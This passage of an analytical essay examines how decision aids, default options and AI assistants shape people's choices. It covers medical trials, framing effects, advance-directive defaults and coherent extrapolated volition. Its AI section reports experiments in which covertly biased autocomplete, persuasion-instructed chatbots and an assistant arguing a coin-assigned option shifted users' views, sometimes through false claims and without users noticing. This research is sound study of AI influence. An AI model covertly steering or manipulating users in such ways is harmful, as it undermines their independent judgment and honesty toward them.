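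A designer can easily check whether two lists use the same typeface and level of detail, but will find it much harder to check whether readers process the lists without bias, because that requires some idea of what an unbiased reader would conclude. Equal detail can even mislead readers when, for example, an operation has one serious risk and a drug has six trivial ones, because describing each risk at the same length makes the drug look more dangerous.

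### What the trials found

The Cochrane review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) covers 209 randomized trials with 107,698 participants and 71 different decisions. Compared with usual care, the aids raised knowledge scores by 11.9 points out of 100. People who used them were 1.94 times as likely to have accurate expectations of the risks, and 28% less likely to leave the decision to a clinician. They regretted their decisions about as much as other patients did.

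Patients who used a decision aid were 1.75 times as likely as those under usual care to make an informed choice that matched their values. If 40% of patients did so under usual care, for example, 70% would do so with an aid. Cochrane is only moderately confident in this result because it comes from only 21 of the 209 trials.

A measure of whether patients' choices match their values depends on how researchers find out what those values are. Asking a man to rate the importance of incontinence may make it more important to him. If researchers record his values after this exercise, his ratings and his choice may match because the exercise influenced both. Recording his values beforehand would avoid this problem, but he may not yet know enough about the options to have a view. The measure also requires patients to be informed, so someone who would have chosen the same treatment anyway can count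 as a success just by learning the facts.

Earlier editions of the review found that the aids changed what people chose. In the 2014 edition, by Stacey, Légaré and colleagues, people who used an aid were 21% less likely to choose major elective surgery and 13% less likely to choose a PSA test, which screens for prostate cancer. The 2017 edition also found that people who used an aid were less likely to choose major surgery.

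A later review of 58 trials by Cheng, Bansback and colleagues, *Patient decision support interventions for candidates considering elective surgeries*, found no overall effect on whether patients chose surgery. In the 42 trials that supplied figures on treatment choice, patients with an aid were 0.97 times as likely to choose the more invasive treatment (margin of error 0.90 to 1.04). They were 30% less likely to choose surgery on the lower spine but 12% more likely to choose preventive removal of the breasts, ovaries or womb, though these differences between operations could be due to chance (P = 0.08). The reviewers judged that all the aids compared the options fairly, although only 11 met every item on a 16-item IPDAS checklist.

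### Steering or a clearer view?

The total number of people who choose surgery is a poor measure of an aid's influence, because changes of mind in opposite directions cancel out. An overall effect close to zero, like the one Cheng and colleagues found, is therefore compatible with a large effect on individuals.

Suppose an aid reduces the number of patients who choose surgery from 50 in 100 to 40. Perhaps ten patients had overestimated what surgery could do for them, or perhaps the aid overemphasized complications. To find out which, we could compare patients with different values. If an aid helps patients understand what they want, those who most fear complications should move away from surgery, while those who most want relief from pain should move toward it. An aid that steers patients would tend to move both groups in the same direction.

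But correcting a common mistake can also shift patients' choices in the same direction. If nearly all patients overestimate how much back surgery helps, accurate figures will make surgery less popular whatever their values. Researchers therefore also need to know what patients believed beforehand and whether the aid's figures were right.

The comparison with usual care is also limited because usual care in these trials ranged from general information to nothing at all, and it does not give patients ample time to think. The choices patients make under usual care are therefore not the unaided endpoint U, so choosing differently with an aid does not necessarily mean departing from U.

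I think the trials suggest that most of these aids inform patients more than they steer them. Patients who use them learn more, estimate risks more accurately, and are not consistently more or less likely to choose surgery. An individual aid could still steer patients, because an average over 42 trials can hide opposite effects from different aids.

### The same figures as survival or as death

A decision aid usually changes both the facts people have and how those facts are arranged, so trials of these aids cannot separate the two effects. An older experiment changed only the arrangement. McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982), with the psychologist Amos Tversky, asked people to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. The participants were 238 patients with other chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians. Some received the figures in the top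 half of this table, and others those in the bottom half.

| Out of 100 patients | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Survive the treatment | 90 | 100 |
| Alive after one year | 68 | 77 |
| Alive after five years | 34 | 22 |
| Die during treatment | 10 | 0 |
| Dead within one year | 32 | 23 |
| Dead within five years | 66 | 78 |

In a 1986 article, Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that 18% of participants chose radiation when they read about survival, compared with 44% when they read about death, a difference of 26 percentage points. All three groups, including the physicians, found surgery more attractive in the survival version. Professional training did not remove the effect, just as it did not remove order effects among philosophers.

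*On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* reports two other changes that made surgery more attractive. One was to name the treatments, which adds evidence because people already have beliefs about surgery and radiation. The other was to give life expectancy instead of the chances of being alive or dead at various times. This also changes the information, since an average lifespan does not show how many patients die during the operation. Of the three changes, only restating the chances of survival as chances of death leaves the information the same.

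In Herbert Simon's terms, the survival and death figures are informationally equivalent, because anyone can turn one set into the other by subtracting from 100. They are almost computationally equivalent too, since each subtraction takes about a second. Larkin and Simon's 1987 paper may help explain why such an easy inference makes so much difference. It divides problem solving into searching for information, recognizing that it is relevant, and drawing an inference from it. Arrangement mainly affected search and recognition. In the lung-cancer problem, readers immediately notice the danger of the operation when they see "10 deaths against none". The danger is easier to overlook in "90 survivors against 100", because readers have no particular reason to do the subtraction.

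One objection is that the wording may itself be evidence. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued in 2006 that a speaker's choice between equivalent descriptions conveys information. For example, people are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, so a listener can reasonably infer something about its past. Likewise, a doctor who says that 90% of patients survive an operation may be hinting that it is a good idea. This is a good defense of patients who respond to their own doctor's wording. In the experiment, however, the researchers decided who would read which version, so the wording was no guide to the merits of surgery and misled anyone who took it as a hint.

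### Why no layout is neutral

The IPDAS remedy is to give both survival and death rates, so that nobody has to think of doing the subtraction. This is a clear improvement, but it does not make every inference equally easy. The top half of the table has six figures, which a reader could compare in 15 pairs, and seven of these pairs are adjacent (three across and four down). The full table has 12 figures and 66 pairs, of which 16 are adjacent. Adding the death rates makes some comparisons easier but lowers the share of adjacent pairs from about a half to about a quarter.

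Rearranging the figures would only change which comparisons are easy. If each treatment had its own paragraph, readers would more easily notice how survival falls over time, but less easily notice how surgery compares with radiation at each point. Any page has to put something first and place some facts closer together than others, and a video or a conversation also has to present facts in some order.

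Randomizing each patient's layout would prevent a systematic push across the whole group. But each patient would still see only one layout, much as someone who draws a satisfying assignment at random receives only one.

Some layouts are better than others. Designers can test several on similar groups of patients and avoid those that produce unusual choices. If two layouts lead to the same spread of choices, the difference between them probably does not matter for that decision, even if one makes some inferences easier. Six figures are few enough for a nurse and a patient to go through every comparison together.

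After that, the patient still has to weigh ten deaths during the operation against twelve more people alive after five years. No calculation can determine how much each should count, and the layout may still influence the patient's judgment. More time would help patients make the comparisons they had missed, but those who read different versions might not make the same choice.

### The box that was already ticked

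An *advance directive* is a legal document in which people state what medical care they want if they become unable to decide for themselves. In *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues tested how much the form itself affects these choices. Between 2010 and 2012 they recruited 132 outpatients in Philadelphia who were at least 50 years old and had incurable chest diseases. The patients were filling in real directives, and the researchers randomly assigned each patient one of three forms.

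All three forms offered the same options. One had comfort care, which aimed to relieve pain and suffering, already marked as the default. Another had life-extending care marked, and the third had no marks. Patients could reject a default by crossing it out and initialing another option. Of the patients who returned a completed form, 77% chose comfort care when it was the default, 61% when there was no default, and 43% when life extension was the default. The forms had similar effects on choices about particular treatments. For example, 54%, 45% and 26% respectively declined a feeding tube.

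The difference of 34 percentage points between the two default forms is a rough estimate of the share of patients the default influenced. Because patients received the forms at random, the groups should have been similar. If a default never drives anyone away from the option it favors, about 43% of patients would choose comfort with either default form, 23% would choose it with neither, and the remaining 34% would choose whichever option was already marked. Each group had only about 30 completed forms, so sampling error alone could put the true difference anywhere from about 11 to 57 points.

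*Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020) found a similar pattern in a larger trial of 515 seriously ill patients at 20 clinics, 264 of whom returned valid directives. The shares choosing comfort were 63.5%, 49.5% and 37.5%, in the same order as before. However, the defaults had no detectable effect on the patients' later care, including the number of days they spent out of the hospital. *Structuring healthcare advance directives* found that, among cancer patients in China, a comfort default raised the share choosing comfort from 16.3% to 32.6%, and a life-extension default raised the share choosing life extension from 37.2% to 66%.

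Choices made on the form without marks can't be assumed to match what patients would choose unaided, because Halpern and colleagues listed comfort first on it, and people tend to choose the first option on a list. A patient who leaves the form blank also gets a default, because relatives and doctors then decide, and routine care tends to extend life.

After the patients in the first trial returned their forms, an investigator telephoned them. The investigator explained what a default was and how the other forms differed, read their choices back to them, and asked if they wanted to change anything. None of the 95 patients who had returned a form changed a choice about care. Two decided to reconsider, but one changed only the person who would make decisions on his behalf, and the other never sent back a new form.

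Halpern and colleagues conclude that many seriously ill patients have no deep-seated preferences about care at the end of life. That is plausible, since people rarely make such choices and cannot learn from experience whether they chose well. But the telephone call also had a default. Patients who said nothing kept their earlier answers, while those who wanted a change had to complete another form and have two witnesses or a notary sign it. Some may have kept their choices for the same reason they had accepted the option already marked on the form.

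### Does the choice survive the counter-arguments?

Cailloux and Meinard's account of deliberated judgment suggests testing whether people can defend a conclusion by their own standards instead of whether they would have reached it unaided. A proposition is *justifiable* for a person if a decisive argument supports it, meaning an argument that nothing ever defeats in that person's eyes. It is *untenable* if, for every argument in its favor, there is a decisive argument that always defeats it.

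To apply the test, an analyst gives an argument for a proposition and then raises counter-arguments. Whenever the patient accepts a counter-argument, the analyst must find a reply that the patient also accepts. If the analyst thinks a proposition is not part of the patient's deliberated judgment, the analyst must find a counter-argument to each argument for it that the patient accepts. An analyst can do this with a single patient and needs no data on people without the aid.

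Suppose a patient chose comfort because they did not want to suffer. The investigator calls and tells them that comfort was already marked on their form, while other patients received forms with a different option marked or none. This is a counter-argument to their choice, but they can reply that not wanting to suffer is still a good reason for it. They keep their choice, as did every patient the investigator called.

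Life extension, however, survived the same counter-argument among patients who had chosen it. If about a third of patients would have chosen whichever option was marked as the default, many of them would presumably have defended either choice. Cailloux and Meinard accept that two incompatible propositions can both be justifiable, and they think decision support should reveal when this is so. For a patient who would defend either choice, the accurate conclusion is that both kinds of care are acceptable. The form records only one, and the default selects it much as a SAT solver selects one of several acceptable answers.

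The default therefore fails the same-endpoint test, because at least one of the forms must move patients away from U. The choices it produces may still pass the test of deliberated judgment, which I think is the better guide to whether a patient can stand by a decision. Passing that test does not show that the form was neutral, however, since patients may successfully defend the results of two forms that push in opposite directions.

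The lung-cancer figures can produce a different result. Suppose a patient favors surgery because more people are alive after five years. The risk of the operation seems to defeat this argument when they read about 10 deaths, but not when they read about 90 survivors, so the argument is not decisive. If every argument for either treatment depends on the wording in this way, neither treatment is justifiable, but neither is untenable. The test then shows that the patient has not yet reached a stable judgment, whichever treatment they choose that day.

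One telephone call is a weak version of this test because the investigator raised only one counter-argument. A stronger version would give every patient the best arguments for comfort and for life extension, explain the default, and then ask them to fill in a new form with no option already marked. If patients from the three groups then made similar choices, the default would have had only a temporary effect. If the groups still differed, it would have had a lasting effect on choices that patients could still defend.

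Even the stronger version would leave out some arguments, because an analyst never knows all the arguments that might change a person's mind. A patient who rejects a counter-argument today may also accept it tomorrow. Cailloux and Meinard prove that an analyst can still identify the deliberated judgment under certain conditions. One condition is that if a person wavers over whether one argument defeats another, some further argument must defeat the first. They call their initial conditions "quite heroic", then show that weaker conditions are enough and need to hold only for a limited set of arguments that covers the topic.

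Presentation can also affect the test, because a reworded counter-argument may succeed where the original failed. Cailloux and Meinard similarly point out that experiments on whether people accept the principles of utility theory depend on how the researchers presented the arguments. The source of the counter-arguments matters too, because a skilled persuader, whether a surgeon or a chatbot, may answer every objection that a patient thinks of. The test is therefore more convincing when the objections come from someone who did not design the aid and does not care which treatment the patient chooses.

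## Language models that help people write and argue

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can influence a conclusion less visibly and in more ways than a form with one option already marked. They suggest wording, set out options, and argue for one side. To measure this influence, researchers usually assign some people at random to a model and others to a *control group*, which works alone or chats with a model about something unrelated.

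### Finishing other people's sentences

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant, based on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their text whenever they paused for three quarters of a second. Hidden instructions made the suggestions favorable to social media for about half of these participants and critical of it for the rest.

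In any given sentence, people with the favorable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the opposite direction. Convenience explains some of this, because the effect was largest among the people who finished fastest. But it was still about half as large among those who took four to six minutes, and on average people wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions.

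In a survey afterward, 45% of those who had used the favorable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Few users had noticed anything odd. More than half of the people whose own opinion the assistant opposed still called its suggestions balanced and reasonable. At the end, Jakesch and colleagues also asked everyone what they had believed before they started. Those answers also differed between the groups, by 14% of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary), and people who misremember their old opinion can't easily report that a tool changed it.

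Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, published in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. The topics included standardized testing, the death penalty and voting by felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift.

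It is not clear how the suggestions change people's views. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that they shifted people's views more than ready-written arguments did, so they can't work only by supplying arguments the writer had not considered. The researchers think that people persuade themselves by writing the biased opinion, but this doesn't fully explain why views shifted even when people did not accept the suggested text. Perhaps a suggestion mainly determines what the writer thinks about next.

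Both teams used assistants with a strong, deliberate slant. An ordinary assistant would presumably shift each person's views less, but if millions of people use the same one, it could shift all their views in the same direction.

### Arguing openly

A model can also try to change someone's mind. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several AI systems with human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. The table shows how much further each persuader moved participants' ratings than the control conversation did.

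| Persuader | Shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | 13.9 |

The 56 debaters, including four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves and done about eight hours of paid research. In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised it by 7 pence.

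The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write messages of human length at human speed. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People were barely more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of the claims were false.

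Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested the same worry more directly by having models argue for or against conspiracy theories that 3,996 Americans were unsure about. Both kinds of argument substantially changed average belief, and arguing against the theories was not consistently more effective. Later corrections could undo the effect of arguments for the theories. Telling the models to use only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies.

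These models had instructions to persuade, which a general assistant usually lacks. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), a model that only gave information had no detectable effect on political opinions, and the data ruled out any effect large enough to matter by a threshold the researchers had set in advance. Models with instructions to argue for a side did change people's opinions.

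In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's existing opinion on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group had an unmodified chatbot, and a third had the unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, and the single open conversation shifted it by the equivalent of 21 points.

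Eight weeks is much longer than one conversation, but people probably don't often discuss a given economic policy with a chatbot, so the covert version may have had few chances to argue. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments likely exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a debate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly finds no evidence outside research settings of the effects the experiments suggest.

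This is reassuring about elections but much less so about deliberation. Someone who asks an assistant whether to take a job abroad, and then asks what it thinks, has chosen to start the open conversation, so the 21 points may be the more relevant figure for them.

Warnings seem to work better against open argument than against suggested wording. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that people were harder to persuade if they knew the chatbot was meant to persuade them. One version of the notice showed them the chatbot's exact instructions before the chat. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also found that a little preparation helps. A plausible reason for the difference is that people can discount an argument when they know which side the debater is on, but a writer told only that suggestions may be biased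 has to judge each half-finished sentence while trying to finish it.

### Choices with two defensible answers

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) studied specialists doing their own work, whereas in the persuasion experiments a model argues about a policy that participants cannot affect. Fifty analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to evaluate a fictional advice program for farms. They made four decisions about method, such as how to measure productivity and which farms to include, and then recommended whether to extend the program. Each decision had two reasonable options, and a coin toss determined which one the assistant argued for. It argued honestly, and the analysts did not know that it had been assigned an option.

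On the four decisions about method, the analysts chose the favored option 86% of the time. So they chose an option about 14% of the time when the assistant argued against it and 86% of the time when the assistant argued for it, a difference of 72 points. By the reasoning used for the two default forms, about 72% of these choices depended on the coin, compared with 34% for the forms.

According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time if the assistant then disagreed with them and 6% of the time if it agreed. The comparison is useful because both groups had the same assistant and differed only in what it argued.

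The assistant had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favored extending the program to every farm, 54% of analysts recommended that, compared with 36% when it favored something else. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* notes that this difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance in the study's main analysis. But the recommendation also depended on the numbers, which depended on the four earlier decisions. In an exploratory analysis, the coin tosses for those decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the program, whereas always guessing the more common one would have been right 61% of the time. An analyst could therefore reject the assistant's opinion on the final question and still reach a conclusion that the assistant had largely determined through the earlier decisions.

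Afterward, 77% of the analysts justified at least one choice with the assistant's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the assistant. More than half thought the recommendation was more their own than the assistant's. This is a problem for the test of deliberated judgment, because these analysts could defend their choices with the assistant's reasons, but would probably have defended the opposite choices equally well if the coins had landed the other way.

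TecnoAndroid notes that both options were sound, so an analyst who followed a good argument for one of them was acting reasonably, not surrendering to the assistant. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) makes the related point that such decisions depend on the experience and values of whoever makes them. The assistant resembled a SAT solver that returns one of several satisfying assignments, except that it also gave reasons for its choice.

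The trial cannot show what the 50 analysts who used the assistant would have chosen without it. Another 11 analysts worked without the assistant, but they did so by choice and had less experience on average, so they are not a proper control group. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who used the assistant, and six of the 11 made serious errors of method, compared with three of the 50.

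### Questions with one right answer

On a reasoning puzzle, by contrast, researchers can tell whether a model has led someone toward the correct answer or away from it. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat cost $1.10 and the total $1.20.

In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles, to study "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. One group worked alone, and the other could consult a chatbot that the researchers had set to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). People consulted it on more than half of the questions. Brian's Newsletter's *The AI Mind Trick* reports that accuracy rose by about 25 percentage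 points when the chatbot was right and fell about 15 points below the unaided group's when it was wrong. Digital Today reports that 73% of users accepted wrong answers, and that time pressure made this worse while rewards and immediate feedback reduced it.

By these figures, a chatbot that was right on more than 37.5% of the questions would raise average accuracy, since 0.375 × 25 equals 0.625 × 15. Current models do far better than that on puzzles like these, so accepting their answers is usually sensible. It is riskier when someone else can choose which questions the model gets wrong, as Dai pointed out about textbooks.

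In July 2026 Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro released five experiments in which 3,132 people answered hard questions and could always say they didn't know. The researchers deliberately used a model that was usually wrong on these questions. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, 44% of people without the model admitted they didn't know and 27% were right. With the model, 3% admitted it and 9% were right. If both figures are shares of all answers, wrong answers rose from 29% to 88%. With the model, paying people for accuracy raised the share who admitted they didn't know only to 8% and the share who were right only to 16%.

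Most of that increase came from people who would otherwise have given no answer. Unlike a conservative extension, a language model can give these people a wrong answer, and they may have nothing to check it against.

### The control group has not finished thinking

On the puzzles, the correct answer is a fair guide to what people would conclude with more time, since anyone who adds up the prices will notice the mistake. Questions about social media or the death penalty can't be handled this way. The experiments on them compare aided people's views with what other people think after a few minutes, which is not the unaided endpoint U.

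Jakesch's experiment would produce the same data whether the assistant moved people toward the conclusion they would have reached without it or away from that conclusion. In the control group, 35% said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of the group whose assistant favored social media. Suppose that a year of reading and discussion without an assistant would raise the control group's figure to 50%. The assistant would then have moved people most of the way to where they were already going. If the year would instead lower the figure to 25%, the assistant would have doubled the gap between people's present and eventual views, from 10 percentage points to 20.

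Knowing that an argument changed someone's mind doesn't help either. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, sensibly distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. But even when a model gives good reasons, it is a pure speed-up only if the person would eventually have found those reasons alone. False claims are easier to classify, because someone with ample time and a library would probably discard most of them. So the finding that false claims persuade about as well as true ones is some evidence that part of the movement in people's views is away from U.

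Experiments that push people in opposite directions are more informative, as with the default forms. Even without knowing U or having a control group, researchers can tell that at least one group in the trial with analysts was 36 points or more from U. This applies only to what the analysts concluded that day.

Opinions often move back later. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study of British policy issues, found that 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, and 2,782 of them rated the same proposals. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4.

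People who drift back toward their old opinion after being persuaded may have forgotten the argument rather than rejected it on reflection. Someone who heard a good argument in November and can't recall it in September will drift back without having found anything wrong with it. If they then studied the subject, they might come across the argument again and change their mind for good.

### A longer experiment

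A better test would have people study the question between the two measurements. Researchers could choose an issue that people can learn about, such as a proposed tax, and randomly assign participants to four groups. One group would use no model, one would use a model that sets out the considerations on both sides, one would use a model that argues for the tax, and one would use a model that argues against it. Everyone would then spend six months reading, discussing the tax with other participants and answering objections in writing, without a language model, before giving their opinions again.

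If the group without a model had by then reached the view that the group that heard the case for the tax held on the first day, the model that made that case would seem only to have sped up deliberation. If all four groups had converged on a different view, the models' influence would have been temporary. If the groups that heard opposite cases still disagreed, that would suggest that the models had changed people's conclusions, or that six months was too short for the groups to converge.

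To test directly whether people would have reached the same considerations alone, the researchers should also list every argument the models used and check how many the unaided group found. Recording opinions at the start would also help, since people's memories of them are unreliable. Jakesch and colleagues avoided this in case stating an opinion made people stick to it, but researchers could ask only half of each group and see whether asking made a difference.

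Such a study would be expensive. By the statistical standards used for the toaster, detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between two groups, each split about evenly in opinion, takes about 390 people per group, and a difference of 2 points takes about 9,800. Many participants would drop out over six months, and those who stayed might be unusually interested in taxes. It would also be hard to keep participants away from language models, which hundreds of millions of people use every week. For most moral and political questions, nobody recorded how people's opinions developed over months of study before these models existed, and volunteers who have never used one are becoming harder to find.

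## Coherent extrapolated volition: knowing more and thinking faster

A powerful enough AI might be able to predict what people would conclude after decades of thought, which no experiment can follow them long enough to find out. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that a very powerful AI should act on what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured for longer in one another's company. The AI would predict, or extrapolate, everyone's wishes under these conditions and act where those wishes strongly agree, which is what "coherent" means here.

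### Fred's diamond and the banana

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is box A but his *volition* is box B, because he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. Fred could not have learned this by thinking harder, so the "knew more" condition adds evidence. By the same-endpoint test, telling Fred where the diamond is counts as a pure speed-up only if he could otherwise have opened the boxes.

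"Thought faster" supplies computation. Suppose you plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought, you would predictably find and prefer a simpler method that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. An AI that suggests the simpler method saves you that week without changing the conclusion you would have reached.

Yudkowsky then blurs the distinction by saying, "arbitrarily" in his own word, that thinking faster also covers thinking smarter, which includes giving a person's existing mental processes more computing power or more neurons. A larger mind may have thoughts that the original would never have had, however fast it ran. In mathematics the difference is often small, because someone who can't keep eight premises in mind can still check a proof line by line on paper. On a moral question, the answer may depend on how eight considerations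 strike a person who holds them all in mind at once, which the smaller mind can't do.

Learning where the diamond is helps Fred get something he already wants, but learning computer science can give someone an aim they could not have stated before. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist. The computer scientist wants to know whether a large random pattern in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, could eventually die out completely.

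The clause about being "more the people we wished we were" adds neither evidence nor computation. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect other people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. Few people would disagree, but the AI reached this result by giving Fred's wish to be free of hatred priority over his wish to kill Steve.

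None of the clauses specifies how the AI should present new knowledge to the imagined Fred, or in what order. The closest one requires the AI to extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would want, which leaves the choice of presentation to the person whose opinions it may change.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky describes three ways in which an extrapolation can be unreliable, though he warns that the measures are ad hoc. One is *spread*, or unpredictability. If you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, the AI should record that chance instead of picking an answer. This is close to treating the unaided endpoint U as a range. Another is *muddle*, or self-contradiction, as when you would not want a banana if you got one but would complain if you didn't.

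Yudkowsky uses *distance* to mean how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now, and how firm the steps leading to it are. This differs from the distance between probabilities used so far. Telling Fred about the diamond moves his choice by 1 on the probability scale, but the distance in Yudkowsky's sense is short because Fred would agree at once.

| Distance | Reaction to an explanation | Example |
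|---|---|---|
| Short | The person readily agrees | Fred should get box B |
| Medium | It seems obvious, but only after long education and argument | Fred should not kill Steve |
| Long | The person finds it incomprehensible | Distant future selves value cheesecake enormously |

Spread, muddle and distance replace the yes-or-no answer of the same-endpoint test with degrees. Spread is how uncertain it is that the person would reach a conclusion, muddle is how inconsistent the wish is, and distance is how hard it would be for the person to understand it now. All three limit what an AI may do. Preventing something requires less agreement among people than bringing about something specific, and a "yes" loses weight faster than a "no" as spread, muddle and distance increase. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand.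 Yudkowsky thinks this may not justify encouraging people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

The limits also apply to whole populations. A weak, muddled preference among 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one among 10%. The AI also need not predict anyone exactly. It could be enough to be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to some proposal. If spread and muddle are too high, the AI should leave the question open, ask a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

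Two days after writing the rules on influence, Yudkowsky began to doubt them. The AI's first task was to work out what kind of system people would want, and that system might replace it entirely. Rules that demanded compromise could make a bad first version hard to replace, so he would include them at the start only if they didn't interfere. The rules might therefore be missing when the AI made its most important decision. As a further safeguard, he considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

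Short distance also protects less than it appears to. The analysts who used Claude Code readily adopted whichever of two sound methods it argued for, so both methods were a short distance from what they already thought. Spread should catch such cases, because an AI that tried both arguments would see the analysts' answers change. But an AI detects spread only across the conditions it varies. Suppose Fred would support a policy 90% of the time if he studied economics before ethics, and 10% of the time if he studied ethics first. If the AI tries each order equally often, it finds an even split and leaves the decision to Fred. If it always teaches him economics first, it finds 90% support and may act on it.

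Yudkowsky expected some questions to have a large spread. In his example, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers and would need years of education before he could write a safe AI. Versions of Fred in different branches of the quantum universe would probably write different AIs. Even so, the present Fred, who doesn't know what a paperclip is, would not want an AI that covered the solar system with paperclips.

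The programmers' choices also matter. Different starting designs might lead to different final systems that each approve of themselves, and Yudkowsky was content with this as long as all of them were good to live under. If the first design turned out badly, he would allow the programmers about three tries, which he counts as 1.6 bits of influence over the future, by the same measure used earlier for a SAT solver's choices. That figure covers only the choice among finished designs. Within a single design, twenty yes-or-no decisions about what the imagined Fred learns first would add up to 20 bits.

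### The fully informed adviser

Philosophers had debated similar definitions for decades before Yudkowsky's proposal, but as theories of what is good for a person, not as instructions for a machine. Richard Brandt defined "good" as what it is rational to desire, meaning what one would still desire after a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) describes this process as repeatedly and vividly picturing every fact that could affect one's desires, drawing on logic, publicly available evidence and the science of the day. Brandt's limit to current science excludes undiscovered facts, so it resembles Cailloux and Meinard's pragmatic reading of "all the arguments".

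Peter Railton's version separates the informed person from the person who needs advice. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, summarizes it as the view that something is good for me if my fully informed self, considering my situation, would want me to want it. In Railton's example, a traveler called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids. The separation avoids the problem of the student who no longer needed a tutor after working out relativity.

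Shemmer objects that the adviser can't reasonably want me to have a desire that would be irrational for me, and that whether a desire is rational depends on how I could come to have it. So the adviser's recommendations are limited by what the adviser could reliably tell me. Lonnie can understand a sentence about dehydration, but if the adviser's reasons depend on having lived a very different life, it may be impossible to explain them to me. In that case, the adviser has to recommend something else.

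David Velleman's objection to Brandt concerns the word "vividly". One can represent the same fact in many ways, and each may affect a person's desires differently. For example, a smoker could learn about lung disease from a table of death rates, a photograph or a patient's diary. All three can be accurate, and both the photograph and the diary are vivid. Even if the smoker goes through all three, someone still has to choose their order and how often to repeat each one. The survival and death figures for lung cancer show how much the choice of representation can matter even when the facts are identical.

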